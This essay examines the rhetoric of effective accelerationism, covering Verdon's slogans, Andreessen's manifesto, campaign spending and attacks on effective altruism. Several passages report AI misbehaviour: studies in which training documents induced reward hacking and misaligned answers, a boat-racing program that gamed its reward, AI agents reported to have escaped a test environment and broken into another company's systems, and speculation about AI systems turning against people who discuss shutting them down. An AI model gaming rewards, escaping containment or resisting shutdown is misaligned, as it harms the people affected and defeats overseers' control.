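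Some of what he wrote under his own name had as little support as his tweets. BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million* calls his December post about the company "cryptic" and says it gave little technical detail. Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* reports that the company later published a short technical paper and promised chips "many orders of magnitude" faster and more efficient than existing ones. Founders often announce things this way, partly to protect trade secrets, so this is weak evidence of carelessness, but it does show that using a real name isn't enough to make someone supply evidence.

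The slogan "Accelerate or die" also stayed in use. Lonsdale's interview with Verdon is titled *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him again for the Manifold podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, whose notes introduce the guest as Beff Jezos and put Verdon's name in brackets. One chapter is called "Accelerate or Die". The first full chapter sets AI doom against hyperstition, Nick Land's word for a fiction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. The physics behind e/acc takes up almost 23 minutes, and a chapter on debating "doom narratives" takes six. The chapter titles show that his themes had hardly changed in the two and a half years since Forbes named him, though the host may have chosen the titles, and they can't show how well he answered objections.

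Being publicly identified seems to have changed where Verdon argues more than what he argues. He may sound milder in a long interview than on Twitter, but the setting would explain that, since people using pseudonyms are also milder in long conversations.

### Which claims the pseudonym weakened

The pseudonym most weakened the claims that rested on his word. While nobody could trace the account, his remark that engineers at big companies had come to hate themselves was close to gossip. The unmasking showed that he had worked at one of those companies, which made the remark more credible, though it is still the testimony of one witness with a movement to promote.

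The pseudonym also made his recommendations less credible, and naming him did not restore their credibility. When someone urges the world to build AI faster, readers consider who will gain, and most of his readers could not do that until December 2023. Once they could, they should have trusted his advice a little less. For the same reason, his word adds little support to the forecast that AI will not end in catastrophe, though it is not evidence against that forecast either.

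The pseudonym did not weaken claims that came with their own support, because readers can assess those without knowing who wrote them. An economist can dispute the founders' view that markets find and use energy better than planners, and a physicist can check their thermodynamics.

The pseudonym is also not much evidence that Verdon was careless. Careful people in technology hide their names from their employers too, so they are probably about as likely as careless people to use a pseudonym. His fault was that he campaigned for faster AI without telling his readers that he ran an AI company. He could have briefly disclosed this in his profile and kept the pseudonym.

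## Advocacy by meme and slogan

Verdon's pseudonym also let him play a role. In the July 2026 Manifold interview, he called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" whose manner he did not want people to connect with his own. He said Twitter's algorithm rewarded both fierce agreement and fierce disagreement, so opinion on any question settled at two extremes. He saw only one camp in the AI debate, the people who feared AI, and took the opposite extreme, even if his own opinions lay somewhere in between.

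Verdon's tweets are weak evidence of what he thinks about AI risk, because he would have posted much the same things whether he believed them fully or only in part. His long interviews are a better guide.

### How the label spread

Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first known uses of the label to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when several Twitter users took credit for it. One announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". Earlier accelerationists had already used tags such as "u/acc" to distinguish left, right and "unconditional" camps. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an unofficial transcript of a Twitter Space that Andreessen joined, Jezos recalls that his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety and decided to "troll them a bit" with the name.

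Anyone could adopt the label by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter name. Studio Dirt quotes a user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people". Readers can see from a tag which side someone is on, but not which accelerationist views they hold, and seeing many tags makes the side look large.

The founders worked out their ideas in Twitter Spaces at three or four in the morning, with five to twenty people listening. Bayeslord says in the diyhpl.us transcript that they put a "joke label" on beliefs many people already held, and were surprised by how fast it spread. They were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum where much of the writing about AI catastrophe appears, so they published their principles and let sympathetic readers work out the rest. He calls this an unintentional experiment in being hard to read, and says it "helped minimize the attack surface area".

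He was frank about a real fault. Critics can't refute a claim that nobody has stated clearly, and without a clear claim, a reader using Anderson's test can't tell whether the founders ignored objections to it. The founders became easier to criticise that July, when they published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. His account also suggests why the label's popularity is weak evidence of its merits. The label may have spread among people who already agreed with it, in which case its popularity reflected how many of them there were.

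The founders have been open about wanting e/acc to spread. Jezos said in the same Space that it was "designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". He said that talented friends had grown depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and that he had heard of suicides. He wanted a "viral ideology" that would get people building things. He has also called e/acc an "optimism virus", a phrase Lex Fridman quotes on his podcast, and he told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral.

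### What people can argue with a meme

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for anything in a culture that spreads by copying, such as a tune or a catchphrase. Online, the word usually means an image, phrase or joke that people copy and alter.

Political memes are much older than the word "meme". In May 1754 Benjamin Franklin's newspaper printed a woodcut of a snake cut into pieces, each marked with the initials of British colonies in America, over the words "Join, or Die". Franklin gave readers a conclusion, that the colonies should unite, and a hint of the reason. Readers could supply the premises themselves, that a snake in pieces is dead and that the colonies were as divided as the snake.

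Theorists disagree about whether a picture can be an argument. David Fleming (1996), in *Can Pictures Be Arguments?*, said no, because viewers can't separate a picture into a claim and its support, though a picture can support a claim that someone makes in words. J. Anthony Blair (1996), in *The Possibility and Actuality of Visual Arguments*, thought pictures can give reasons but usually present one side's case without the objections to it. Most memes have captions that can state a claim, so Blair's concern matters more for them than Fleming's. Captions seldom have room for evidence, for a qualification such as "in most cases", or for what would change the author's mind. When a meme leaves viewers to supply a premise themselves, they may not notice that it needs support.

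A joke is also easy to disown. Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee (2008), in *The Logic of Indirect Speech*, consider a driver who hints at a bribe to a police officer. A corrupt officer takes the hint, while an honest one can't prove that the driver offered anything. Someone who makes a claim as a joke is similarly protected, because supporters take the point and a critic who objects can be told it was only a joke.

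Verdon gave a small example on Manifold when the host, Steve Hsu, asked what he says to someone at a party who fears that AI will kill everyone. Verdon replied that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder, then took it back, saying "No, no." Hsu said that most of them do, and Verdon agreed. He then moved on to another answer, so it's unclear whether he would defend the claim.

The fair response to a claim made in a meme or slogan is to ask whether the speaker means it. If he does, he should give some evidence, and if he doesn't, he should stop repeating it. Careful people joke too, so one joke is almost no evidence of carelessness. Repeating a claim after disowning it when challenged is much better evidence.

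People who warn about AI also use memes. The best known is the machine that turns everyone into paperclips, which illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could be disastrous if a powerful system pursued it without limit. The image conveys that idea well but gives no reason to expect that such a machine will exist. As with e/acc, readers have to look for that reason in longer writing.

### "Accelerate or die"

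Verdon's best-known slogan has the same form as Franklin's. He explained it at length on Manifold, and with the reasons he gave there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Living things and societies compete to persist in a world that keeps changing.
2. Those that adapt faster replace those that adapt more slowly.
3. A society adapts fastest by developing technology, above all AI, as fast as it can.
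4. So a society that holds back will die out.
5. We don't want to die out.
6. So we should develop AI as fast as we can.

The argument also has to assume that developing AI as fast as possible won't itself kill the people who do it, which people who fear a catastrophe deny. Verdon's slogan presents accelerating and dying as the only two options, which leaves out the possibility that people accelerate and die anyway.

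Verdon also softened "die" when questioned. When Hsu restated the slogan to mean that faster groups will outcompete slower ones, Verdon replied, "You just get faded out, right?" Losing influence is a real harm, but much milder than death. Hsu later joked that anyone who declines to accelerate can join the Amish, a Christian group that restricts its use of technology. The Amish population of North America has more than doubled since 2000. Verdon could fairly answer that the Amish live under the protection of a technologically advanced country, but that would still mean that not everyone has to accelerate.

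Verdon himself qualified the second premise, saying there is "always a trade-off" because something that changes very quickly loses its resemblance to what it was. If so, people have to decide how fast to go, and the word "accelerate" doesn't specify a speed.

The fourth step assumes that a rival keeps going while a cautious society slows down. If everyone slowed together, no one would fall behind. Verdon thinks a joint slowdown is impossible in practice, because he expects that China and the United States would secretly break any agreement to pause and that enforcing one worldwide would take a tyrannical government. These are serious arguments that readers can compare with the history of arms control and other treaties, but nobody could infer them from the three-word slogan.

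He also sets no deadline. If a cautious society were still flourishing in fifty years, a believer could say that it would die later. Without a date or a definition of "die", nobody can say what would count against the slogan.

### What people share

*Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (Brady et al., 2017) examined more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. The study didn't measure how well people supported their claims, but a post can gain readers by using such words without offering any support. Similarly, Verdon told Manifold that a long, nuanced post takes him forever and few people read it, whereas he can send a hundred tweets a day and get far more views.

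Suppose, with invented numbers, that one e/acc post in ten contains a real argument, and that such a post gets a tenth as many views as any other. Arguments would account for about 1% of the views, and someone scrolling through Twitter would underestimate how often supporters argue by a factor of about nine. Opponents distort the sample further by sharing the silliest posts to mock them.

The most popular posts are therefore a poor guide to any movement's best thinking. But this is a better excuse for ordinary supporters than for Verdon, who chose his style because it would spread. He says that some people attack the style but "you can't argue against the results", meaning attention and the influence on policy that it brings. He can't reasonably object when people judge e/acc by the posts he most wanted them to see, though they should still look at the longer texts before deciding that he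 has no better arguments.

### Does fear of AI bring catastrophe about?

Verdon's considered answer to the worried partygoer was that people tend to "hyperstition" the outcomes they think about. He told Manifold that someone obsessed with an AI catastrophe makes it more likely, and that it becomes much less likely "if you stop thinking about it". He described several ways that dwelling on an outcome could bring it about. People who study the worst possible viruses may let one escape. A company preoccupied with cyberattacks may train its models to carry them out, which he says Anthropic did with its Mythos and Fable models. People who talk of unplugging machines and bombing data centres may make enemies of AI systems, if those systems ever come to care about their own survival. He also thinks people who feared human-level AI gave the heads of the AI laboratories the idea of building it.

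That last, historical claim has some support. John Greer, a filmmaker who joined the interview, reminded Verdon that Sam Altman had given some credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI catastrophe. Greer added that people in Yudkowsky's circle now regret having helped AI along. Verdon agreed that the "doomers" had "spawned the current market cycle". But an accelerationist should welcome that effect, and it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that fear holds AI back.

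Researchers can also test whether writing about dangerous AI affects the models themselves, because developers train large language models on enormous amounts of public text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and traces the model's images to sacred texts, science fiction and online communities. When Shanahan asked the model in a whisper to write about its situation, it produced a story about "Charlie", an AI system that longs for freedom while an organisation watches it. But his prompt had hinted that somebody might be watching. The story shows that the model could draw on familiar plots about AI, but not that those plots affect its behaviour in ordinary use.

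Two later experiments tested for an effect on behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wanted. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as doing this often or never, without showing any examples. The documents raised or lowered the models' tendency to reward hack. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the worst behaviour, but every method they tried left subtle traces.

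In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues varied the amount of writing about AI in the text from which models first learn. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave more misaligned answers when the text included extra documents about misaligned AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

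Verdon is probably right that what people write about AI can influence how AI systems behave. The size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain, because both teams used documents written for the experiment, and a model's answers to test questions may not match how it acts in use. The findings also suggest that developers can reduce the effect by filtering the text they train on, or by adding stories in which AI behaves well, while people go on publishing warnings.

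The fear could still be justified. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody worries about it and 12% if many people do. Verdon would be right that worrying raises the risk, but even 10% would be alarmingly high. To show that the fear is mistaken, he needs a reason to think the risk would be tiny if nobody worried, and hyperstition doesn't provide one.

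Worry can also lower a risk by prompting people to act. Verdon compared people who fear AI to somebody who sees a water bottle at the edge of a table, feels anxious about the cameras nearby and wants to do something about it. He meant this as a criticism, but the obvious response is to move the bottle, which keeps it from falling.

AI systems can also misbehave without learning from alarming stories. In 2016 OpenAI reported in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that it had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, caught fire, and never finished the race. The program had learned from the game, not from anyone's writing. If a few extra documents can make a language model behave worse, Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster also looks less reassuring, because documents can't change how a toaster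 behaves.

Lonsdale, whose podcast notes praise e/acc, claims that hopeful science fiction came before the space and digital ages, and that darker stories later soured people on technology. That order doesn't show that the hopeful stories caused the advances, and dark fiction can attract people to technology too. Verdon named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer kills most of the crew, among his favourite films. When Greer pointed out that the AI in it had not gone well, Verdon said the film had got him into science fiction.

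### When memes lead to arguments

The best defence of e/acc's style is that memes attract people, who can then find the arguments elsewhere. Verdon told Manifold that his tweets are no good for nuance but that he is happy to argue carefully on podcasts. He has done some of this, starting in March 2023, when he and bayeslord, still pseudonymous, took part in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. Machine Learning Street Talk later hosted his debate with Connor Leahy, though it advertised the event as a showdown with the world's "second-most famous AI doomer".

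Verdon also says that former "doomers" often write to thank him, and that some started companies instead of joining AI safety labs. If so, e/acc does win converts. But he describes people who felt better and more in control of their lives, not people who had examined the case for catastrophe and found an error in it.

The defence holds when the longer text supports the same claim as the meme. Franklin's newspaper printed the snake with an article about the French threat, and that summer he took a plan of union to a congress in Albany. The plan set out who would govern the united colonies and how they would raise taxes and soldiers. Colonists who had liked the snake could now examine the plan, and their assemblies rejected or ignored it.

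Verdon's longer explanations support a weaker claim than his slogan makes. They describe fading out rather than death, and they treat speed as a trade-off. As late as July 2026, four years after the *Notes*, he said he was looking forward to setting out his ideas more carefully in peer-reviewed papers. The defence also applies only to people who go on to read or listen to the explanations. Someone who added "e/acc" to a profile because the joke was funny has no better reason than before to think AI is safe.

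Memes can also drive people away. The musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in a Twitter Space in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and causing non-profits to press for regulation, according to The New Atlantis. That October the columnist Ezra Klein argued that the contempt for much of society in what he called reactionary futurism would turn people against policies that favour growth (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Verdon believes that events have proved such critics wrong. "We won," he told Manifold, "at least for now", citing the Trump administration's AI policy, though he added that the pendulum might be swinging back.

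## Naming opponents as enemies

Verdon could say that Twitter made him louder than he is. Andreessen has no such excuse for "The Enemy", a passage in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he signed and published on his firm's website. He doesn't seem to have disavowed it. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which he discusses the manifesto with his co-founder.

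### Bad ideas and the people who hold them

Andreessen says that his enemies "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He then says that a "demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for sixty years, and gives twelve names for it, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He says that many of the ideas behind the campaign come from Communism.

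The twelve have little in common. Trust and safety is what internet companies call their work against fraud, harassment and child abuse images. Risk management is routine in banks and insurance companies. "Existential risk" got its current meaning from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who hopes people will use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Andreessen doesn't say which of the twelve come from Communism or how he knows.

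Andreessen argues against only one of the enemies he names, the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He objects that it would have stopped nearly all progress since fire. This is a serious objection to strict versions of the rule, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar one in a book. But Andreessen also claims that the principle's inventors wanted to stop nuclear power, whereas historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, in which clean air was a leading concern.

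Andreessen promises to attack only ideas, but his enemies include institutions "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding" and an "unelected", "delusional" expert class. He ends by saying that the people "captured" by the bad ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of the weak towards the strong, and that it causes them to hold mistaken values.

In his defence, Andreessen names no living opponent, offers to help the people he calls "captured", and invites them to join him. That is much milder than calling them wicked. But he still replaces a claim about ideas with a claim that the people who hold them are bitter. If he had given reasons why existential risk is a bad idea, people who worry about it could have answered them. They can do little about a charge of bitterness except deny it.

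Andreessen also gets some of his opponents' wishes backwards. He describes deceleration, together with "de-growth" and depopulation, as a wish for fewer people and "more suffering and death". People who want to slow AI because they fear extinction may be wrong about the danger, but they want fewer deaths. Misrepresenting opponents is one of the faults Anderson counts against a speaker's honesty.

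### The claim that slowing AI is murder

Earlier in the manifesto, Andreessen writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. He adds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that a prevented AI would have averted "a form of murder". 404 Media took him to mean that impeding AI in any way is murder, which is a fair reading of "any". His argument appears to be:

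1. AI would save people who will otherwise die.
2. Slowing AI delays this, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Anyone who stops a rescue kills the people it would have saved.
4. Killing them in this way is murder.
5. So slowing AI is a form of murder.

AI can very plausibly save lives. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though the company's own staff did much of the research.

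Whether a slowdown leads to deaths depends on what people slow down. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training only for systems more powerful than GPT-4. Driverless taxis and programs that read X-rays don't need such systems. A pause might delay the discovery of a new drug, but patients would get the drug no later if it would otherwise have spent those months waiting for a clinical trial. Some slowdowns would probably lead to deaths, but Andreessen gives no reason to think that every slowdown would.

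Philosophers have long disagreed about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference does not matter in itself. He imagined two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds that his cousin has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. Most people think the second man is about as bad as the first. But both men want their cousins dead, whereas people who campaign to slow AI don't want anyone to die.

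Andreessen could reply that these campaigners are worse than bystanders because they would use the law to hold back the rescuer. That is a better comparison, and it does make them partly responsible for the consequences. But suppose a coastguard keeps a lifeboat in harbour because he believes it will sink with everyone aboard. If he is wrong, people drown because of his mistake, and he may deserve to lose his job. He still isn't a murderer, since murder normally requires an intention to kill or an extreme disregard for life.

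If failing to prevent a death is murder, then far more people are murderers than Andreessen intends. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent deaths with little sacrifice ought to do so, an argument that inspired the founders of effective altruism. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* reports an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $2.6 billion in donations will save more than 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 a life. By Andreessen's standard, anyone who spends $7,600 on a holiday instead of donating it is a murderer, and so is a venture capitalist who backs a video-game company instead of a vaccine company.

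Andreessen also leaves out the people faster AI might kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent 3 million of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. A six-month delay would then lead to about 1.5 million more deaths. But if engineers could use those six months to cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than about 1 in 5,000, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, the threshold would be about 1 in 500.

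He probably leaves these deaths out because he thinks the chance is close to zero. The charge of murder then depends entirely on his forecast, which his opponents dispute, and gives them no reason to accept that forecast. Bostrom counted both sides in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that delaying technology prevents an enormous number of possible future lives, but that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more because extinction would prevent all of them. His conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet, which many philosophers reject.

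The manifesto's argument would have been stronger with fewer accusations. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) concluded that Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped after the passage about saving lives, but that he spoiled it by adding "a literal enemies list". A largely sympathetic commentary in Fortune objected that he attacked everything between his own extreme and the opposite one, including moderate ideas such as risk management that could help people reach the future he wants.

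### "Doomer" and "decel"

In the 2000s, "doomer" was a common name for people who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial civilisation. In debates about AI, it usually means someone who expects a catastrophe. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", and probably appeals as an insult partly because it resembles "incel", a word for men who are bitter about not having sexual partners.

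"Decel" can be accurate, since some people do want to slow AI down. "Doomer" is harder to use carefully because it covers both someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and someone who is sure of it. The newsletter Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* says the "doomers" want "a U.N. for AI". It treats Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as their allies, though both men run companies that are racing to build more capable AI.

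President Trump went further in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), writing that those who think AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for neighbourhoods are "the same people" who warned about climate change. Many opponents of data centres have no particular view about extinction. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. Grouping all these people together can make a good answer to one of them seem like an answer to the rest.

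### Explaining a belief instead of refuting it

In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they came to be so silly, instead of refuting them. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and Bulver realises that he need never refute anybody. Lewis insisted that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain why they went wrong. The father's claim about triangles is true even if the mother is right about his motives.

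When Andreessen blames *ressentiment* for his opponents' values, he reasons as Bulver does. He promises to explain to them that "their fears are unwarranted", but the manifesto doesn't explain why their fears about AI are. His June essay does give reasons. The diagnosis also fits some of his opponents badly. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. He had little reason to envy the people who build AI, because he was one of the most successful of them.

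Asking about a speaker's motives is Bulverism when it replaces an answer to their argument. Verdon asked whether a worried partygoer had an anxiety disorder, which would have been an example if he hadn't taken it back.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described a further danger in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). People in an epistemic bubble haven't heard the other side, so they may change their minds when they do. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust everyone outside it, so hearing the other side does little good and can even make things worse. If a leader has warned his followers that bitter outsiders will attack him, every criticism seems to them to confirm his warning.

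Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and warns that its systems are dangerous. A listener who considers the engineer a "doomer", who would say this whether or not it were true, will treat the warning as no evidence. That is sensible if the listener has good evidence about this particular engineer. But if the listener calls anyone who gives a warning a "doomer", no warning can ever count as evidence.

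The manifesto doesn't cut its readers off from anyone, and accelerationists read their opponents constantly, even if only to mock them. Andreessen says he believes in free inquiry and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's preference for questions that can't be answered over answers that can't be questioned. But when Dwarkesh Patel replied with counterarguments, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter, according to *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an online encyclopedia's article about the text. People block each other for many reasons, so one block shows little, but Patel had offered the kind of criticism Andreessen welcomes in the manifesto.

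### Campaign money

In 2023 Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates. The network of groups around it says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. According to HR NEWS, the largest named donors include Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon for "Accelerate or Die!", also contributed. Donors needn't be accelerationists, since anyone who invests in AI has a commercial reason to want light regulation.

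Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and he lost his primary in June 2026. But Public First, a rival network funded by Amodei and other supporters of regulation, spent $15 million supporting him. Public First also spent more across the whole campaign, over $63 million compared with at least $54 million by Leading the Future.

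Spending money against a legislator doesn't show whether his law is a good idea. It might make other legislators reluctant to propose laws, and then voters would hear less of the argument. Partisans on each side describe the network's purpose differently. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that the network meant to intimidate legislators (quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Zac Moffatt, one of the network's strategists, described its purpose as leading the world in AI through innovation and "responsible policies".

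The network could also have been more open about its own money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The other side has some awkward arrangements too. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that it barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections.

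In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won, but most of its riskier picks lost. In September, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million. The network still plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

### David Sacks and the question of motive

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, when he became co-chair of the president's council of technology advisers. He has questioned Anthropic's motives since at least May 2025. On the All-In podcast that month, he said that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence, and he suggested that the company had an agenda. Freedom Bunker's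 *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, treats his suspicion as foresight.

Sacks put the two questions in the order Lewis wanted, and he granted that the risks were real, but he only asserted that the evidence was missing. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He gave a better argument in August 2026, when he opposed a plan for a body that would test new models before release. He said that models would have to queue for approval, as drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would overtake the United States. Readers can look up how long such approvals take and consider whether testing software would take as long.

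In September Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to "go ahead" on their own. He pointed out that they had selfish reasons to be careful, since their companies would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If they refused to slow down without regulation, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Urges OpenAI, Anthropic to Voluntarily Slow Down*).

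His test can't distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. A company that wants rules to keep competitors out will ask for a law that binds everyone, and so will a company that fears AI, because its rivals may pass it if it slows down alone. Refusing to go first is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Going first would have been better evidence of good faith, and that part of his challenge was reasonable.

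Sacks's motives are also open to question. He helped write the government's AI rules while keeping financial ties to a venture capital firm with large AI investments, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. As with Verdon's company, this is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but it doesn't show that his point about queues is wrong.

### The attacks on effective altruism

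Sacks's suspicions became close to official policy in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Amodei's call came a few days later. The Defense Department responded by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The standfirst of *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) summed this up as casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

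Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. In the post that Mother Jones quotes, he called the people who warn about it "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised that Americans would soon learn who those people were working for. This is a clear case of the pre-emptive discrediting that Nguyen describes, because Trump told his audience to distrust the speakers before offering any evidence against them.

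*Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared enthusiasm for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The comparison resembles Andreessen's remark about ideas derived from Communism, but Sankar didn't necessarily get it from him, since American politicians and businessmen have called their opponents Communists for about a century.

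A memo by one of Trump's political advisers that circulated in the White House that month did contain some evidence. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser traced the "AI-doom pipeline" to effective altruism and listed Amodei's personal ties to the movement. Some of those ties are real. Daniela Amodei, his sister and Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, and groups linked to the movement have paid for AI safety research for years. But the adviser also brought in veganism, abortion and a supposed preference for "shrimp over families", without connecting them to Amodei or explaining what they have to do with AI.

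Taking effective altruists' money doesn't reliably make people agree with them, either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's president later helped fund Leading the Future. The fear of AI also predates the movement. Singer points out that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in the 1950s that machines might come to dominate people.

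Some of Trump's own officials share the worry. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were unhappy when Sacks persuaded Trump in May to scrap an order that would have required extended government review of new models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Bessent feared AI cyberattacks on the banks, a concern that would be hard to blame on effective altruism.

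### When naming an enemy is fair

Manifestos usually name enemies. Marx and Engels named the bourgeoisie, and in 1909 the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", promised to destroy museums, libraries and academies. So Andreessen's list of enemies, like his manifesto's lack of citations, is only weak evidence that he is careless. But a manifesto can also give evidence against the enemies it names. The American Declaration of Independence lists more than two dozen specific complaints against George III, which his supporters could and did answer.

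Questions about money and motive are fair too. In the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, Wang (2026) examines *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed in July. His article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, uses donation records, grant records and career histories to link the two nonprofits that helped to organise the letter with effective altruism. Readers can check this evidence, which makes it much better than a slogan.

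Some of Wang's links are weak. He notes that Page Hedley, who leads one of the nonprofits, worked from 2024 for a charity that had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. But FTX collapsed in 2022, so the charity got the grant well before Hedley joined. Wang also calls the writer Jason Crawford an effective altruist, though Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress and has published an essay on how his outlook differs from that of effective altruists who focus on the long-term future. Wang shows that the organisers know each other and share funders, which is true of most political campaigns, but he doesn't show a "premeditated" deception.

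His claim about a single coordinated movement also has a difficulty that arises with e/acc. Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, and members interviewed in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) said its values are open to different interpretations.

Critics are also right that many of the people they attack want governments to do more. The 2023 pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause voluntarily, and Amodei asked for government intervention in 2026. Anyone who thinks such powers would end up protecting the largest companies can reasonably oppose them, and Andreessen's list of enemies includes regulatory capture and cartels. But Leading the Future also wants the federal government to act, by adopting a single national framework that would override state AI laws.

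A complete record of who funds whom would not settle the technical question. The news that AI agents had escaped from a test alarmed legislators in July, and it came from OpenAI, even though the company's president was paying for the campaign against strict regulation.

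## Assertion and argument in the founding texts

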